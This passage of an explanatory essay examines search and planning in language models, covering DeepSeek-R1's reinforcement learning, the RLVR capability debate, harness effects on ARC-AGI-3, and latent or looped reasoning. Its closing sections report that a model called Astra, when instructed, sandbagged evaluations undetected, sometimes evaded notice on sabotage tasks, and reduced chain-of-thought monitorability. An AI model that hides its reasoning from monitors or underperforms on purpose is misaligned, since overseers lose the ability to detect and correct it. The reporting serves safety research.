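To rule this out, researchers could use prompts where the most strongly associated word leads to a bad line, such as a request for a poem about carrots that never mentions an animal. A model that compares plans should represent both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, with some estimate of how well each would work, and its estimate for "rabbit" should be low before it starts the line. If researchers then raised that estimate without changing anything else, the model should choose "rabbit" and write a line that leads up to it. If they lowered the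 estimate again, the model should go back to choosing "habit".

Nobody has reported such an estimate in any of the language models discussed here. Finding one would be hard, since a model's evaluation of an ending might depend on many small influences that no single feature captures. Researchers have an easier task when a model writes out its options, because they can count the candidates and see which ones it rejects.

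## Search carried out in written reasoning

The most capable language models of 2026 write long passages of reasoning before they answer. In these passages they try an approach, check it and often switch to another. Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail.

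### How DeepSeek trained its model

The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. A program compared the answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code against tests. The model received one reward for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning between the proper markers. Nobody graded the reasoning or supplied worked examples.

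For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Training scored each response by comparing its reward *rᵢ* with the rewards of the whole group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation

A positive score makes a response more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all equal the mean, and the model learns nothing from that question.

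Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model (R1-Zero) went from solving 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, to solving 77.9%. Its responses grew longer throughout training, and it increasingly re-examined its steps and explored alternatives. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its responses. In one algebra problem, the model broke off its calculation and went back to the original equation.

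Training could develop this behaviour from examples in the base model's data. The paper acknowledges that this data included a great deal of written reasoning, some of it on web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. As a check, the researchers applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before the first reasoning models. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. Reasoning copied from other AI systems is therefore not essential, although human mathematical writing also contains plenty of checking and starting again.

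R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. This reward slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek next combined the model's best solutions with other material (about 800,000 examples in all, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024)) and trained on those. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

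### A tree search that did not help

DeepSeek's researchers also tried to copy AlphaZero. They had the model divide its answers into marked steps and used Monte Carlo tree search to look for good sequences of steps. A value model, which estimates how promising a partial answer is, guided the search. They then trained both models on the answers they found, intending the improved models to guide a better search.

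The loop never worked, partly because reasoning can continue in far more ways than a chess game. The researchers limited the number of branches, which could leave the search stuck on an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best. They also struggled to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning, and AlphaZero's progress had depended on a value estimate that kept improving.

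*DeepSeek-R1* reports that a hand-written tree search failed to improve the model's training, but doesn't present this as proof that the approach can't work. It adds that tree search can improve a finished model's answers if a good value model is available. Still, the model learned a usable search in text, which counts against the view that programmers have to design the planner, at least for problems whose answers a program can check.

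### Backtracking and checking

Reinforcement learning does not have this effect on every model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to two models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama 30%.

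The researchers used another language model to count how often four behaviours appeared in the written reasoning: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before the training began, and its improvement coincided with a rise in checking and backtracking.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on examples of them before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well if they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra forward passes were not enough without a procedure to carry out in them.

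When Llama had seen examples of all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened subgoal-setting and backward reasoning. The models were small and played one simple game, where trying combinations works well, so the same training might strengthen other habits on longer problems.

### Whether training adds ability

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, the model's written search may consist of habits learned from human text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for something close to that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. They measured pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts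 is right.

The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

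The size of a training group helps explain the loss. Suppose the base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. It has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but only a 15% chance in a training group of 16. Most groups therefore contain no right answer to reinforce, while training keeps pushing the model towards approaches that succeed on other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds this pattern in a study of 3,000 prompts. The losses were concentrated on problems the base model rarely solved, and keeping the trained model close to the base model on those problems preserved the rare solutions.

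A base model could also reach right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. For 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school-level mathematics questions, at least one attempt was properly reasoned. They have weaker evidence for their claim that the base model could already produce the trained models' solutions. That claim rests partly on measuring how likely the base model was to write those solutions, which they did for only two competition problems.

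Others have since reported that training can add to what a model can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can improve at simple steps it sometimes gets right, then combine them into solutions it did not produce before. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time solves a problem needing 20 correct steps in a row about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves it about once in eight attempts. The base model would have had only about one chance in 1,000 of solving it within 1,024 attempts, so by the measure of Yue and colleagues this is a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step half the time.

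The results may also depend on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides could be right at different stages of training, since a model may first narrow to approaches that already work and later expand its range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time. They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning does extend its range.

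The improvement still matters for planning. A search that finds the right route in one attempt is far more useful than one that needs 256, particularly when no checker can pick out the successful attempt. The leading models have also gone beyond problems with known answers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. The model can't have retrieved that solution from human text, even if it assembled the proof from familiar steps.

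### What the written steps contribute

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model but trained only R1 to write long reasoning. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much such reasoning helps on different kinds of task.

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
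| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 88.5% | 90.8% |

The gains are largest where a solution takes many dependent steps and much smaller where the model mainly has to recall something. Software repair is an exception, which the paper attributes to limited reinforcement learning on such tasks. The two models differ in their training as well as in how much they write, so the table can't separate the effect of the written steps from that of the training.

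R1 also writes more on harder problems. On competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. A procedure that compares candidate solutions should behave this way, because a harder problem requires comparing more of them. Looking up a stored answer would take no longer for a hard problem than for an easy one.

Making many separate attempts is a poor substitute for a long chain of thought. GPT-4o, an older model that wrote no long reasoning, solved 9.3% of AIME 2024 problems, and taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this only to 13.4%. DeepSeek argues that a model can't use the mistakes in one separate attempt to correct another, whereas within a single chain of thought it can return to the last sound step. GPT-4o may also have been weaker at mathematics, so this is not a clean test either. R1's own search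 isn't thorough. At least one of its 64 attempts was right on 90.0% of the problems, so a single chain of thought often missed a solution the model could find.

### One model, two scores

Another problem with planning benchmarks is that a model may have seen similar plans before. The best model that Kambhampati and colleagues tested in 2024 failed at Blocks World, a puzzle in the benchmark PlanBench, once the names were disguised. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, makes it even harder to rely on remembered plans because it uses unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games.

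GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI traced much of the failure to the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

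OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, showed an even larger gap in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six reasoning-effort settings. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects between turns. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between turns and condenses long records.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
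|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses.

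Astra could still have reasoned in writing at the "none" setting in the bottom row, because the setting controls reasoning effort and the model still produces output on every turn of a long game. The row is therefore not good evidence that Astra plans inside its activations without needing written steps. In the adapter, the run at "none" also cost more than the run at maximum effort ($23,457 against $17,332), so it was not a low-computation run. A proper test would have to prevent the model from writing anything except its moves.

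The adapter adds memory. It contains no tree search or game rules, and the network still chooses every move. The Sokoban network, too, did much worse when researchers erased the plan it carried from one step to the next. A plan that takes many turns to carry out has to be stored somewhere, and a language model stores much of it in the text that the surrounding software saves.

Some of that text is an explicit world model. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next, as in "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". With maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more trial and error than people. Astra's low action count suggests that it works out most of its moves before making them.

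In a third harness, Astra could write and run programs, and it built its own planners. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, a program for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This kind of search runs outside the network, so it doesn't count as "within the model" on either reading. But no person designed it, unlike the search in AlphaZero and LeCun's architecture. The example could support both the view that planning belongs in explicit code and the view that a capable model must know how to plan.

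### Whether a reasoning model is a learned optimizer

If the chain of thought counts as part of the system, a reasoning model comes closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer than any of the networks examined so far, because it writes out the candidates it considers and the prompt states the objective. When a model working on Countdown writes that 8 × 35 is too high and tries something else, it is searching in Vendrov's sense. The same model can write a proof or a travel plan on request, and this flexibility is most of what Wentworth means by search. The Sokoban and chess networks did not show it.

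The search still depends on the network at every step. A breadth-first search has fixed rules for what to examine next and when to stop. In a chain of thought, ordinary forward passes determine which approach to try, whether a result looks wrong and when to give up. R1 considers perhaps a few dozen of the vast number of approaches it could write down for a hard problem. This fits Shah's expectation that heuristics would do most of the selection. However, he also thought search would play a minor role, and comparing approaches in writing matters a great deal for mathematics and programming.

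It is also unclear whether the objective in the prompt guides these decisions. Suppose a model trained on the mazes with red doors is asked to write out a route to a blue one. Its text may name the blue door as the goal while the network still rates branches that lead to something red as more promising. Changing the prompt changes the stated goal, and the behaviour usually changes too. The system is therefore retargetable for practical purposes, but this doesn't show that the network contains a single goal that researchers could find and replace. Reinforcement learning rewarded choices that led to right answers, and nobody wrote down the criterion the network uses to make them.

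Part of that criterion can disappear from the text. Late in the Countdown training, Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and just listed one combination after another until it reached the right one. It still wrote out the candidates, but it now compared them with the target in its activations.

### Whether the search could move back inside

A written token carries little of the information in a network's activations. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it consist of thousands of numbers. A method called Coconut avoids this limit by feeding the last layer's activations back in as the next input, without turning them into a token. The network can still take many steps in a row, but people can't read them because they are vectors instead of words.

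Such a vector might hold several unfinished routes at once, whereas a sentence would have to describe them one after another. At a fork in a maze, it could represent both corridors and drop one a few steps later. A correct final answer doesn't show that a trained network does this, because the network might instead use the extra steps to refine a single guess, as in the experiments on gradient descent inside a transformer. To find out, researchers would have to replace the part of the vector that represents one corridor and see whether the chosen route changes.

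Another way to add hidden steps is to run the same layers several times before each token. Looped transformers do this, and they resemble the recurrent network that learned to plan in Sokoban. Sixty layers used four times give 240 layers of computation in sequence, so the model could do more of its work before writing each token. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used looped transformers in Astra. The safety experts it cites mainly feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of the steps. They were less worried that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable enough to monitor.

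OpenAI's tests show that reading a model's written reasoning has become less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's documentation, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes escaped notice on sabotage tasks.

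These findings don't show that Astra has moved its search into its activations. A model can leave its intentions out of its written reasoning and still use that reasoning to work through a difficult problem, and the findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to hide something. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking sentences, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If that is right, Astra still has to write out its harder plans in a form people can follow.
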